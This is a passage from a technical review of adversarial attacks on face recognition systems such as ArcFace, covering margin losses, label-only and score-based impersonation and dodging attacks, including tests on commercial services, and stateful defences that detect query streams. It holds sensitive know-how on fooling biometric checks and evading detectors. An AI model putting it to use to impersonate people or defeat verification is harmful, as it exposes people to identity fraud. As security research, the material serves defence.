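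L = −log [ e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) / ( e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ_(j≠y) e^(s·cos θ_j) ) ]

With m = 0, this is the usual softmax loss (the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct person) applied to vectors of length one. The scale s, set to 64, is necessary because a cosine cannot exceed 1. With 85,000 people, an image exactly at its own centre and at right angles to all the other centres would get a probability of only 0.00003 with s = 1, but almost 1 with s = 64.

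The margin m makes the loss treat an image as if it were 0.5 radians, or 28.6 degrees, further from its own centre. Suppose there are only two people, and an image lies 40 degrees from its own centre and 60 degrees from the other. Without a margin, the loss is practically zero, so the network learns almost nothing from this image. With the margin, the 40 degrees count as 68.6 and the loss is 8.7, so training continues to pull the image towards its centre.

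### Three margins compared

SphereFace and CosFace, two earlier methods, penalise the correct class differently. SphereFace multiplies the angle to the correct centre, and CosFace subtracts a constant from its cosine. In the two-class case, each method has one boundary that images of the first person must stay behind and another for the second person. The gap between the boundaries depends on the angle between the two centres. With the margins that Deng and colleagues found best, the gaps along the arc between the centres are:

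| Loss | Condition for person 1 | Centres 50° apart | 70° apart | 90° apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, unit vectors | θ₁ < θ₂ | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| SphereFace, m = 1.35 | m·θ₁ < θ₂ | 7.4° | 10.4° | 13.4° |
| CosFace, m = 0.35 | cos θ₁ − m > cos θ₂ | 48.9° | 35.5° | 28.7° |
| ArcFace, m = 0.5 | θ₁ + m < θ₂ | 28.6° | 28.6° | 28.6° |

ArcFace's gap is the same for every pair, while SphereFace's is a fixed share of the angle between the centres, (m − 1)/(m + 1). CosFace's gap is widest between the people who look most alike. If their centres are 50 degrees apart, each person gets only half a degree on the arc. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) object both to this and to ArcFace's constant gap. Their *X2-Softmax* replaces the cosine with a quadratic function so that the gap grows with the angle. *ExpFace* (2025) varies the margin by image, with larger margins for images near their centre, to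 reduce the influence of mislabelled photos.

### The margin ends with training

After training, Deng and colleagues discard the centres and keep only the network that computes embeddings. The margin appears only in the loss, so it isn't used after training either. Any benefit must come from how training has arranged the embeddings, and much of that effect does not carry over to new people.

Deng and colleagues measured this for a ResNet-50 trained on half a million photos. On the training photos, the margin reduced the mean angle between an image and its own person's centre from 50.5 to 38.5 degrees, and increased the angle between neighbouring centres from 59.2 to 65.8. On photos of people the network had not seen, the angle to a person's own centre fell from 34.0 to 28.1 degrees, but the angle between neighbouring centres rose only from 65.6 to 66.6. So for new people, the margin moved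 each person's photos closer together without moving different people much further apart. This still improved verification accuracy from 98.6% to 99.5%.

### In use, the accepted region is a cap

A verifier holds the embedding e of an enrolled photo and a threshold τ. It accepts an image x if

φ(x)·e ≥ τ

On the sphere, the accepted embeddings form a cap centred on e. The attacker probes the decision boundary, which is the set of images that the network maps to the cap's rim, where φ(x)·e = τ. This condition does not include ArcFace's margin m or scale s.

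In identification without a threshold, the sphere divides into one cell for each enrolled person, containing the directions closer to that person's embedding than to anyone else's. The boundary between two people with embeddings e₁ and e₂ is where φ(x)·e₁ = φ(x)·e₂, halfway between them. Enrolling another person can move a cell's borders but does not affect anyone's cap in verification.

In pixel space, both kinds of boundary are surfaces like those of an ordinary classifier, so the same methods apply. The normal vector is the direction in which the cosine, or the difference between two cosines, changes fastest. The smaller images also help the attacker. With 1,000 noisy probes in 37,632 dimensions, the earlier formula gives an estimate whose cosine with the true normal is 0.13, twice the value for a 224-by-224 image.

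### Leaving a cap and entering one

Dodging means leaving one's own cap, and impersonation means entering someone else's. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, put the threshold of many systems at 70 degrees or less, which is a cosine of at least 0.342. For directions spread uniformly in d dimensions, the share that falls inside a cap of angle β is

½ · I_(sin²β)((d − 1)/2, ½)

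where I is the regularised incomplete beta function, as *Improving Federated Learning Face Recognition via Privacy-Agnostic Clusters* (2022) derives from a standard result. For 512 dimensions and 70 degrees, the share is 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁶. The cosine of a random direction with e is typically 1/√512, or 0.044, and the threshold is almost eight times that.

Almost any unrelated image therefore lies outside a given cap, so a dodging attack can start from random noise, as Dong and colleagues do. For an impersonation attack, finding random noise that falls inside the cap would take about 10¹⁵ queries. Until an image is accepted, every query returns the same "no" and the attacker has no boundary point. Dong and colleagues instead start impersonation from a photo of the target, and the attacker then searches between that photo and their own, as in any targeted attack.

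The share is very sensitive to the threshold. At 73.5 degrees, which *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) found most accurate for a public ArcFace model, it rises to 3 × 10⁻¹¹. More importantly, real face embeddings are not uniform. *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations* (Gong, Boddeti and Jain, 2018) estimated that SphereFace's 512-dimensional embeddings vary in only about 16 dimensions. If faces were uniform on a 16-dimensional sphere, a 70-degree cap would contain 8% of them. That is far more than a working system could tolerate, so this model is also too simple, but it shows how much the share depends on the effective number of dimensions.

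The operator's false match rate is a better guide, because it comes from photos of real people. The European border agency Frontex recommends a rate of at most one in 1,000. At that rate, if the trials are independent, an attacker who tries 1,000 strangers' photos has about a 63% chance that at least one is accepted. An attacker with no photo of the target could therefore find a starting point, though it would take many queries.

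A "master face", an artificial face designed to match many people, might shorten that search. Earlier researchers had reported master faces that, on older recognisers, matched 17% to 22% of the people in a test at this false match rate. In *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*, Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022) tested the published faces on ArcFace and five newer systems, and the faces matched at most 0.31% of people. The faces had been designed for other networks, so this result shows that they transfer badly, but not whether someone could design a master face for ArcFace itself.

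Identification without a threshold gives much less protection because it assigns every image, even noise, to an enrolled person. With 1,000 people enrolled, the average cell covers a thousandth of the sphere. Noise images may not spread evenly over the cells, so some people may still be hard to reach with noise.

A cap is also wide, despite its small area. Kim and colleagues show that in a 128-dimensional slice of the 512-dimensional space, the direction closest to a random embedding is typically about 60 degrees away from it, which is inside a 70-degree cap. A face can therefore be limited to directions associated with, say, another gender and still match the target. Their method needs similarity scores to find such a face, so a label-only attacker can't use it directly.

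### From angles to pixels

The case for robustness is that an attacker has to turn the embedding through a large angle. This requires a large change to the image only if the network cannot stretch small changes into large ones. The limit on stretching is the network's Lipschitz constant L, the smallest number for which every pair of images satisfies

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x′‖

Suppose an image lies at an angle α from the enrolled photo, and the cap's rim is at β. The embedding must turn by at least |β − α|, so

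distortion ≥ 2·sin(|β − α|/2) / L

The margin loss rewards larger angles, but nothing in it keeps L small. If a network doubles the angles between different people's embeddings by turning the embedding twice as far for every change in the pixels, the boundary stays at the same distance in pixel space. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain that almost every standard network without attention layers has a finite L, but its value is unknown after ordinary training. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper limit on L, which is usually so high that the guaranteed distance is tiny. A useful guarantee requires a network built to have a known, small L. *LipSim* (2023) builds such a network for a measure of image similarity that, like ArcFace, compares unit-length embeddings by their cosine.

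Tests with random noise give little information about L. *Envisage* (2026) added noise to parts of 51 face images and found that ArcFace's cosine typically shifted by 0.000006 per unit of l2 distance, measured in grey levels. The attacks in *RobFR* suggest that the cosine is far more sensitive in the worst direction. Two photos of one person, each 28 degrees from that person's centre, are about 39 degrees apart if they deviate in unrelated directions. The cosine has to fall by about 0.5 to take such a pair past ArcFace's threshold, and a change with an l2 norm of about 157 grey levels was enough. This is around 500 times the shift per unit that noise caused. The comparison is rough because the networks and image sizes may differ.

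### Angular margins against plain softmax

*RobFR* includes a controlled comparison. Yang and colleagues took one architecture, IResNet50, with five training losses, and set each network's threshold where it was most accurate on a standard set of face pairs. They then used white-box attacks to look for the smallest change that reversed the verifier's answer. The table shows the median for the strongest attack, as a root-mean-square change per value in grey levels out of 255:

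| Training loss | Threshold angle | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 70.0° | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| SphereFace | 68.8° | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| AM-Softmax | 62.7° | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| CosFace | 77.1° | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| ArcFace | 73.9° | 0.81 | 0.62 |

Compared with plain softmax, ArcFace made dodging 4% harder and impersonation 13% easier. All four margin losses made impersonation easier. The threshold is probably part of the reason, because a wider cap is harder to leave and easier to enter. But AM-Softmax had the narrowest cap and was the easiest to enter, so the threshold can't explain everything. None of these networks was usefully robust, since the perturbation was below one grey level on average in every case.

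Yang and colleagues conclude that the architecture matters more than the loss. Their dodging results support this, with medians ranging from 0.59 to 0.85 across architectures trained with CosFace's loss and from 0.70 to 0.85 across the five losses on IResNet50. But for impersonation, medians varied more across losses (0.49 to 0.71) than across architectures (0.39 to 0.55).

Impersonation needed the smaller change on 14 of their 15 networks, although they also call it the harder goal. The angles between embeddings may explain this. If two strangers' embeddings are about 90 degrees apart, as random directions would be, an impersonator has to turn the embedding by only 16 degrees to enter ArcFace's cap, while someone dodging has to turn it by about 35. The cap's tiny area makes an accepted image hard to find by chance, but it doesn't mean the boundary is far away.

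A margin might help more when combined with adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested this on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*. Under a standard white-box attack, adversarial training alone gave 54.0% accuracy. Rescaling the embeddings and class centres to length one raised this to 59.0%, and adding a margin raised it to 59.4%. With another form of adversarial training, the margin added about two points. When the attack used the network's own training loss, the full method's accuracy fell from 59.4% to 55.3%, so much of the apparent gain came from testing with an attack poorly matched to the network.

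### Curvature is unmeasured

No one appears to have published measurements of boundary curvature for a network trained with an angular margin. The flat boundaries of ordinary classifiers are only indirect evidence about a face verifier's boundary, because that boundary is set by a threshold on cosine similarity to one enrolled photo, and face networks are trained on different images with a different loss.

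Dodging and impersonation approach the same verification boundary from opposite sides, so a boundary that curves around the image in one attack curves away from it in the other. If the accepted region is narrow in pixel space, an impersonator's search along the normal can miss it, as in the earlier disc example. Curvature may also change during an attack. On ordinary classifiers, Paiton and colleagues found higher mean curvature at boundary points next to adversarial images than at those between two unaltered test images. An impersonation attack starts at a boundary point between two photographs and moves towards one next to an adversarial image.

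## Attacks on face recognition that answers only yes or no

Researchers have run label-only attacks on ArcFace since 2019, though mostly with older methods than those that now perform best on ordinary classifiers. The attacks work, and with enough queries they need only tiny changes to the image. Systems that also return a similarity score have another weakness: a few scores can reveal the network's internal representation of an enrolled face.

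### The evolutionary attack

Dong and colleagues believed their evolutionary attack was the first decision-based attack on face recognition. It keeps one misclassified image and improves it by trial and error.

1. Draw Gaussian noise on a coarse grid of 45 by 45 by 3 values, with a separate variance for each of the 6,075 values.
2. Keep about 300 of these values, favouring those with a large variance, and set the rest to zero.
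3. Enlarge the grid to the full 112 by 112 pixels by interpolation. Add it to the current image, along with a small step towards the original.
4. Query the result, and keep it if it is still misclassified and closer to the original.
5. After a success, raise the variance of the grid values that changed most in recent successful rounds.

The step towards the original grows when more than a fifth of recent rounds succeed and shrinks otherwise. Without this step the attack would stall, for the same reason that the Boundary Attack needs a separate inward step. With equal noise in all 37,632 dimensions, at the strength the paper uses, a theorem by Dong and colleagues limits the chance of getting closer to less than 1 in 35,000 per round. The real chance is practically zero, and the bound is higher because the proof uses a loose inequality.

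Unlike the Boundary Attack, this method learns from earlier queries by adjusting the variances, though this helped less than the coarse grid did. In dodging attacks on ArcFace with 10,000 queries, the distortion was 4.0 with neither feature. Adjusting the variances reduced it to 3.8, also changing only some of the values in each round reduced it to 3.1, and adding the coarse grid reduced it to 1.4. A 15-by-15 grid was too coarse and left relatively large distortions.

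### Three recognisers compared

Dong and colleagues attacked SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace, using 500 pairs of photos for dodging and another 500 for impersonation. For dodging in verification, they report a mean squared change per pixel value of 1.6 × 10⁻³ for SphereFace, 1.7 × 10⁻³ for CosFace and 2.8 × 10⁻³ for ArcFace after 1,000 queries. After 100,000 queries, it was 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, respectively.

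Multiplying by 37,632 and taking the square root converts these figures to l2 distortions:

| Goal | Network | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging | SphereFace | 7.8 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.70 |
| Dodging | CosFace | 8.0 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.64 |
| Dodging | ArcFace | 10.3 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.78 |
| Impersonation | SphereFace | 6.7 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Impersonation | CosFace | 4.9 | 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
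| Impersonation | ArcFace | 9.3 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.67 |

Dodging ArcFace took about a third more distortion than dodging SphereFace after 1,000 queries, but only about a tenth more after 100,000. The smaller gap is still larger than chance would explain with 500 pairs. For impersonation, the gap disappeared. ArcFace therefore seems to slow the attack more than it increases the distance to the decision boundary.

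Even this modest advantage may not come from ArcFace's loss function. In the public versions listed in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, SphereFace and CosFace use 20-layer networks with 28 and 23 million parameters, respectively, while ArcFace uses a 50-layer network with 44 million. If Dong and colleagues attacked these versions, they were comparing architectures as well as loss functions.

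Under the benchmark's strongest white-box attack, fooling the public ArcFace took a 41% larger change than fooling the public SphereFace for dodging, and a 28% larger one for impersonation. On the shared architecture compared earlier, ArcFace required only a 16% larger change for dodging, and a 2% smaller one for impersonation. The 2021 evaluation *FACESEC* also found that ArcFace tended to be more robust than its rivals, but it describes this as a property of "the ArcFace architecture", so it doesn't isolate the effect of the loss either.

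Hiding the network's weights gave no measurable protection against an attacker with enough queries. Dong and colleagues ran the white-box attack PGD on CosFace and searched for the smallest distortion that worked. PGD needed distortions of 0.80 for dodging and 0.55 for impersonation, while the evolutionary attack reached 0.64 and 0.45 after 100,000 queries. A white-box attack designed to minimise the distortion might have done better.

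An impersonator doesn't need the enrolled photo. The main tests started from that photo, but starting from another photo of the same person gave almost identical distortions after 100,000 queries.

In identification, the system compared each image with 500 enrolled people and returned the nearest. Dodging ArcFace took a distortion of 0.78, the same as in verification, but impersonation took 0.99, up from 0.67 in verification. An impersonating image had to be closer to the target than to any of the other 499 people.

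### The commercial test

Dong and colleagues also attacked Tencent's face verification service, using ten impersonation pairs and 10,000 queries per pair. The service returned a similarity score out of 100, but the researchers gave the attack only a yes or no, counting any score above 90 as a yes.

Against the service, the evolutionary attack's typical change was 13 grey levels per value, compared with 33 for both the Boundary Attack and OPT. Against ArcFace, the evolutionary attack's change was only 1.6 grey levels after the same number of queries. By this measure the service was about eight times harder to attack, although ten pairs are too few for a precise figure. The paper doesn't explain the gap, but the unknown network, the threshold and the service's image preparation could all have contributed.

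### Changing only the face

The background of a photo does little to identify the person in it, so noise there is mostly wasted. *Geometrically Adaptive Dictionary Attack on Face Recognition* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) confines the evolutionary attack to the face. The method fits a three-dimensional model to the photo, keeps the noise on a flat map of the face's surface, and projects that noise back onto the image before each query. For impersonation, it starts by placing the target's face on the attacker's photo, so the background is already correct.

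Because the map has the same layout for every face, the attack can also reuse noise from earlier victims. For a new dodging attack, it picks the noise that worked on the most similar face and strengthens it until the system makes a mistake.

Byun and colleagues tested 500 pairs per task on a ResNet-50 trained with ArcFace. The mean l2 distortions on LFW, a standard set of face photos, were:

| Attack | Dodging, 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | Impersonation, 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 |
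|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 17.5 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 22.2 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 11.4 | 3.8 | 2.3 | 18.7 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| Evolutionary | 13.7 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 14.8 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Evolutionary, face only | 8.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 10.9 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Evolutionary, face only, reused noise | 6.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 | – | – | – |

The evolutionary attack's dodging result after 10,000 queries matches the 1.4 that Dong and colleagues found. Confining it to the face reduced the distortion by 42% after 1,000 queries but by only 17% after 10,000. Part of the early gain probably comes from a closer starting point, since the background no longer has to be repaired. Reusing noise also stopped helping by 10,000 queries. (Byun and colleagues found a second use for the background, which is to hide the attack from a detector that looks for similar queries.)

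They repeated the tests on CurricularFace, a deeper and more accurate network, and concluded that it was more robust, but the difference depends on the attack. The evolutionary attack needed slightly more distortion on CurricularFace, 1.5 instead of 1.4 for dodging on LFW, while HopSkipJumpAttack and Sign-OPT needed slightly less.

There appear to be no published tests of GeoDA or SurFree on ArcFace. HopSkipJumpAttack is the closest substitute, since it estimates the boundary's normal, as GeoDA does. The flat-boundary formula gives a rough estimate for GeoDA. The public ArcFace model's median white-box distortion for dodging was about 0.60, so with noise in all dimensions and 5,000 queries, GeoDA would reach about 3.8. That matches HopSkipJumpAttack's measured result and is worse than the evolutionary attack's 2.7. Low-frequency noise would probably reduce GeoDA's distortion, as the coarse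 grid did for the evolutionary attack.

A verifier has only two answers, so impersonation, which turns a no into a yes, is technically an untargeted attack. GeoDA could also be used to attempt it, though its search might miss a narrow region of accepted images.

### How alignment and thresholds change the results

Both sets of tests on ArcFace used photos that were already cropped and aligned, so the noise went straight into the network. A deployed system first finds the face in a larger photo, rotates and scales it to a standard position, and crops it. This resamples the pixels and can destroy carefully placed noise.

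Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, measured the effect on transfer attacks that protect photos from recognition, a form of dodging. Only one of the 13 published methods they examined had been tested on images aligned this way. When they put the same protected photos through a realistic system, one standard attack's success rate fell from 54.8% to 24.4%. The success rate of a second attack, which concentrates its changes on the face, fell only from 92.9% to 86.0%.

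Resampling weakened fine-grained noise the most. Moving the sampling positions by half a pixel of the network's input weakened the standard attack by up to 55.5 percentage points, depending on the network. In a separate comparison, the average loss was 31 points for noise at the full 256 by 256 resolution and 0.4 points for noise enlarged from a 64 by 64 grid. The smooth noise of the evolutionary attack should therefore survive resampling fairly well.

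Another advantage of query attacks is that every label already includes the effect of alignment, provided the attacker sends complete photos to the real system. The attack therefore keeps only changes that still work after alignment. Parlayıcı and colleagues achieved a similar benefit for transfer attacks by including the alignment step in the optimisation, which raised the standard attack's success rate from 24.4% to 74.6%. They didn't test query attacks, so the number of extra queries that alignment requires is unknown. Noise on the face can also shift the detected positions of the eyes, nose and mouth, which may make the boundary less smooth.

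Reported success also depends on the similarity threshold. Ten of the 13 methods used the same four thresholds, one per test network, which later papers had copied from earlier ones. These thresholds were supposed to accept 1% of strangers, but on whole photos they accepted 2.3% to 5.4%. A threshold that is too lenient makes dodging look harder than it is and impersonation look easier. With corrected thresholds, the measured impersonation success of two published methods fell by about half, from 30.2% to 14.1% and from 31.6% to 14.7%.

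Small changes in the threshold can greatly affect an attack's success rate. *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems* (2026) reports transfer attacks on ArcFace at three thresholds. As the threshold tightened from 76 to 68 degrees, the success rate of the best attack fell from 37% to 7%.

In tests by Byun and colleagues, the evolutionary attack still needed a distortion of 1.8 for impersonation on LFW after 10,000 queries, but only 1.0 on CPLFW, whose poses vary more. The threshold may also explain this difference. Byun and colleagues chose the most accurate threshold for each dataset separately. Photos of one person in different poses are less alike, so the best threshold for CPLFW is probably more lenient, which would make the cap wider and easier to enter.

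### What a score reveals

Many commercial services return a similarity score along with, or instead of, a decision. If the score is the cosine between the submitted image's embedding φ(x) and the enrolled embedding e, each query gives

s = φ(x)·e

This is a linear equation in the 512 unknown entries of e. An attacker who knew φ(x) for each query could solve for e after 512 independent queries. In practice the attacker doesn't know the service's network and has to estimate φ(x) with a different one, so the equations hold only approximately. Commercial services also convert the cosine to their own scale.

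The attacker doesn't need all 512 equations, because a match only requires an embedding inside the cap. A hundred scores determine the part of e that lies in a 100-dimensional subspace. If e were a random direction, the cosine between this part and e would be about √(100/512), or 0.44, which is enough to pass a 70-degree threshold. Thresholds that accept only one stranger in a million require a cosine between 0.52 and 0.55 on the networks in the 2026 study below. But real embeddings are not spread evenly, so well-chosen queries reveal more than random ones.

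In 2025, Kim and colleagues showed that 100 scores were enough to impersonate people on Amazon's face comparison service with over 93% success at its default threshold of 80 out of 100. At a threshold of 99, which Amazon recommends for law enforcement, the attack succeeded at most 13.7% of the time in their main tests. The attack also aimed to give the face a chosen attribute.

A stricter threshold no longer prevents such attacks. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) reported a 92.8% success rate on LFW at a threshold of 99 in *Breaking High Confidence*, again with 100 scores per person. On two other photo sets, they succeeded for 95% and 97% of people. Against three open-source recognisers, with thresholds set to accept one stranger in a million, their success rate ranged from 33% to 89%. Most earlier score-based attacks needed between 4,000 and 300,000 queries.

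The resulting faces often looked unlike their targets to people. The researchers submitted them as image files, so the results don't show whether the faces would fool a system that uses a camera, which may also check for a live person.

### What withholding scores protects

The attacker learns from a label only whether φ(x)·e reaches the threshold τ. If the system accepts one stranger in a thousand, the answer for a stranger's photo carries 0.011 bits of information on average. At one in a million, it carries 0.00002 bits, because the answer is almost certain to be no.

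An attacker with no photo of the target may have nothing better to submit than random strangers' photos. If the system accepts one stranger's photo in a million, 100 photos give this attacker about a 0.01% chance of being accepted, and finding an accepted photo would take about a million tries. With 100 scores, by comparison, an attack on Amazon's service had a success rate above 90%. If the system accepts one in a thousand, the attacker without scores would need about a thousand tries, only ten times as many queries as the score-based attack. Withholding scores therefore protects much more when the threshold is strict.

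Withholding scores mostly stops helping once the attacker has an accepted image. A binary search between an accepted and a rejected image finds a point where the similarity φ(x)·e almost equals the threshold τ, so about ten labels give the attacker one equation instead of one inequality. An attacker with a photo of the target can also start the evolutionary attack immediately. Withholding scores therefore mainly protects people whose photos the attacker can't get, and keeps the attacker from recovering their embeddings.

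Both score-based papers describe hiding the score as an obvious defence, but each raises a problem with it. The 2026 paper notes that insiders, such as a service's own developers, might still see the raw scores. The 2025 paper says that returning only a decision may conflict with rights to an explanation under European law, because services usually satisfy those rights by providing confidence scores. The second objection seems weaker, because a score such as 87 doesn't explain why the system rated two faces as similar.

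## Defences that look for attacks in the stream of queries

A decision-based attack typically sends hundreds of nearly identical images, so the series is easy to notice even though a single query can look like an ordinary photograph. A stateful defence stores past queries and looks for patterns across them. It can't detect a transfer attack, which sends only the finished image.

### The trace of an attack

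GeoDA's queries form a few dense clusters of probes, one around each boundary point, with a few more queries along the lines that lead to these points. If the noise added to a boundary point has a standard deviation of 0.005, two probes from the same cluster are about 2.7 apart in l2 distance, however far the attack still is from the original image. HopSkipJumpAttack's clusters are much denser because its noise is far smaller. Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025) found in *Mind the Gap* that HopSkipJumpAttack uses 96% of its queries for such probes and 4% for binary searches.

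SurFree's queries lie on circles instead. On a circle of diameter d, two queries whose angles differ by Δ are d·sin Δ apart. When the current image is 10 from the original, the queries at 30 and −30 degrees are 8.7 apart, and those at 10 and −10 degrees are 3.4 apart. At a distance of 1, the gaps are a tenth as large. SurFree's queries are therefore widely spaced at first and get closer together as the attack nears the original.

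The attacks also differ in how many of their queries get a wrong label. GeoDA sets its noise so that about half of its probes do. About half of SurFree's directions fail, and each failure produces six right labels in a row. A successful direction produces one wrong label on the circle, followed by a binary search of about five queries, roughly half of which get wrong labels. One failure and one success together therefore produce three or four wrong labels in 14 queries, or about a quarter.

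The queries of an attack are much closer together than unrelated photographs are. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) reports that consecutive attack queries were, on average, 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ImageNet photographs.

### Measuring the distance to earlier queries

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed the first defence of this kind. The defence handles each query as follows.

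1. A small network encodes the image as 256 numbers. Its training pulls altered copies of one picture together and pushes different pictures apart.
2. The service stores the encoding in the user's history.
3. It finds the 50 nearest encodings in that history and averages their distances from the new one.
4. If the average is below a threshold, it raises an alarm.
5. After an alarm, it clears the history and can close the account.

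Comparing raw pixels would be simpler, but a slight rotation can change so many pixels that two copies of a picture look very different. The service would also have to keep its users' pictures, which takes more storage and raises privacy concerns.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of the training images would raise an alarm if someone sent them all in random order. Averaging over more neighbours allows a higher threshold at the same false-alarm rate, which forces an attacker to spread the queries further apart. The benefit levels off at about 50 neighbours, and each extra neighbour delays the first possible alarm.

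They tested two targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity limit of 0.05. The Boundary Attack took 14,720 queries on average and triggered 288 alarms. A label-only version of NES, which estimates a gradient from random samples, averaged 325,200 queries and 6,377 alarms. Both attacks triggered an average of one alarm per 51 queries, the detector's maximum rate.

Both attacks still succeeded every time. The detector only makes them harder to run, because the attacker needs a new account after each alarm. The number of accounts needed has also fallen since 2019. At one alarm per 51 queries, a SurFree attack of 500 queries would take about ten accounts. DPAttack needed only about 20 queries for each success on commercial services, too few to raise an alarm.

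Byun and colleagues tried a similar detector on face recognition, with a different measure of similarity and a memory of 100 queries. They ran dodging attacks on ArcFace with 100 photos and 10,000 queries per photo. The detector could raise at most one alarm every 50 queries, or 200 per photo. On average, Sign-OPT triggered 166 alarms per photo, the evolutionary attack 188 and HopSkipJumpAttack 191. Sign-OPT may have triggered fewer because it uses a larger share of its queries to search along a line, 28% according to the supplement to *Mind the Gap* (2025).

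### Comparing fingerprints

Blacklight replaces the distance measurement with a comparison of hashes, short codes computed from parts of the image. For a 32-by-32 colour picture, it works like this:

1. Round each value from 0 to 255 into a bin 50 wide, so that 103 and 108 become the same number.
2. Write the 3,072 rounded values in a row and slide a window of 20 values along it, one step at a time. This gives 3,053 overlapping pieces.
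3. Hash each piece together with a secret random number, the salt.
4. Sort the hashes and keep the top 50 as the image's fingerprint.
5. Flag the query if it shares more than 25 hashes with any stored fingerprint.

Small changes to a picture leave most of its values in the same bins, so the two versions share most of their hashes. Sorting selects the same hashes for the same picture every time, but an attacker who doesn't know the salt can't predict which ones it will select.

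Blacklight compares each query with those of all users, so switching accounts doesn't help the attacker. It rejects flagged queries without returning a label. Li and colleagues tested five attacks on four image sets, and Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded. On ImageNet, it flagged 98.3% of HopSkipJumpAttack's queries, the first after an average of seven queries. It flagged 94.9% of the Boundary Attack's queries on ImageNet, the first after an average of 48, but only 68.8% on CIFAR-10. When Blacklight rejected flagged queries, none of the attacks succeeded within 100,000 queries.

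The 2019 detector flagged fewer than 2% of the queries in the same CIFAR-10 attacks because it cleared its history after each alarm. Attackers who continued from new accounts succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

Blacklight detects very short attacks less reliably. Li and colleagues simulated attacks with 10 queries, and Blacklight detected 91% of those based on HopSkipJumpAttack but only 31% of those based on label-only NES. With 50 queries, it detected at least 89% of the attacks of every type.

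A fingerprint of 50 hashes takes up 1,600 bytes, so a million queries need a little under 2 gigabytes. Searching them takes milliseconds, while comparing one image with a million stored photographs pixel by pixel took 23 minutes. To limit storage, the service can empty the database every day. An attacker could then spread an attack over many days, but the fastest attack tested would take about three years when spread out this way.

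PIHA, a detector from 2023, uses a perceptual hash, which is designed to stay the same when a picture changes only slightly. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) describes how PIHA computes this hash. It blurs the image slightly, keeps only the hue, adds up the hue in blocks of 7 by 7 pixels, and then records the local pattern of differences between neighbouring blocks. Because PIHA relies on hue, it doesn't work on greyscale images.

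### Watching how queries change

GWAD, a detector by Park and colleagues, examines the changes between queries rather than the images themselves. It subtracts each query from the next and computes the cosine of the angle between successive changes.

For probes around one boundary point, the cosine between consecutive changes in the query is almost exactly −0.5. Three noise vectors u₁, u₂ and u₃ of length one are nearly perpendicular in thousands of dimensions, so the changes u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂ each have length of about √2 and their dot product is about −1, which gives a cosine of about −1/2. In a binary search, all points lie on one line, so the cosine is 1 or −1.

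The cosines from ordinary queries have almost the same average, −0.49 on CIFAR-10, because unrelated photographs are also roughly independent of one another. But they vary widely, with a standard deviation of 0.39, while an attack's cosines concentrate around a few values. GWAD makes a histogram of the last 256 cosines, and a small neural network classifies it as ordinary use or as one of six known attacks.

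Park and colleagues compared three detectors on CIFAR-10, using 100,000 queries from each attack. The shares of queries flagged were:

| Attack | Blacklight | PIHA | GWAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 24.0% | 38.1% | 99.98% |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 97.9% | 98.8% | 100% |
| NES | 99.96% | 94.7% | 100% |
| QEBA | 96.5% | 96.8% | 100% |
| SurFree | 98.8% | 71.0% | 100% |

GWAD's training set did not include QEBA or SurFree. QEBA arranges its probes in the same way as HopSkipJumpAttack, so they should produce the same peak at −0.5. SurFree alternates between positive and negative angles, so successive changes point in nearly opposite directions. For the angles 30, −30, 20, −20, 10 and −10 degrees, every cosine between successive changes is −0.98. Some attacks in the training set also have a peak near −1, which may be why GWAD recognised SurFree.

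The test did not include GeoDA, but its probes also add independent noise to one point, so GWAD should detect them too. The figures for SurFree are averages over long attacks of up to 5,000 queries per image, so they don't show how well the detectors do in the first few hundred queries, when SurFree's queries are most spread out.

GWAD can work with fewer than 256 cosines. With histograms built from only 16 queries, it still detected the two attacks tested at least 99.4% of the time. However, it depends on the order of the queries, which is a problem when many users' queries arrive mixed together. An extended version, GWAD+, therefore stores a 128-byte outline of each of the last 100 queries and analyses only queries that resemble an earlier one. In a test on CIFAR-10, this step removed all the legitimate queries and kept over 99.5% of the attack queries.

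### Honest users who send similar pictures

Low false-alarm rates usually come from tests with unrelated photographs in random order. But some honest users send long series of similar pictures, such as frames from a security camera, and two people who upload the same popular photograph produce identical fingerprints. For this reason, *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) argues against comparing individual queries and proposes an alternative.

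Park and colleagues measured how often the three detectors flagged honest queries:

| Honest queries | Blacklight | PIHA | GWAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, random order | 0.16% | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| Street scenes from a moving car | 2.17% | 1.43% | 0% |
| Infrared images taken from the air | 16.92% | – | 1.29% |
| Heads from successive film frames | 25.47% | 26.19% | 17.99% |

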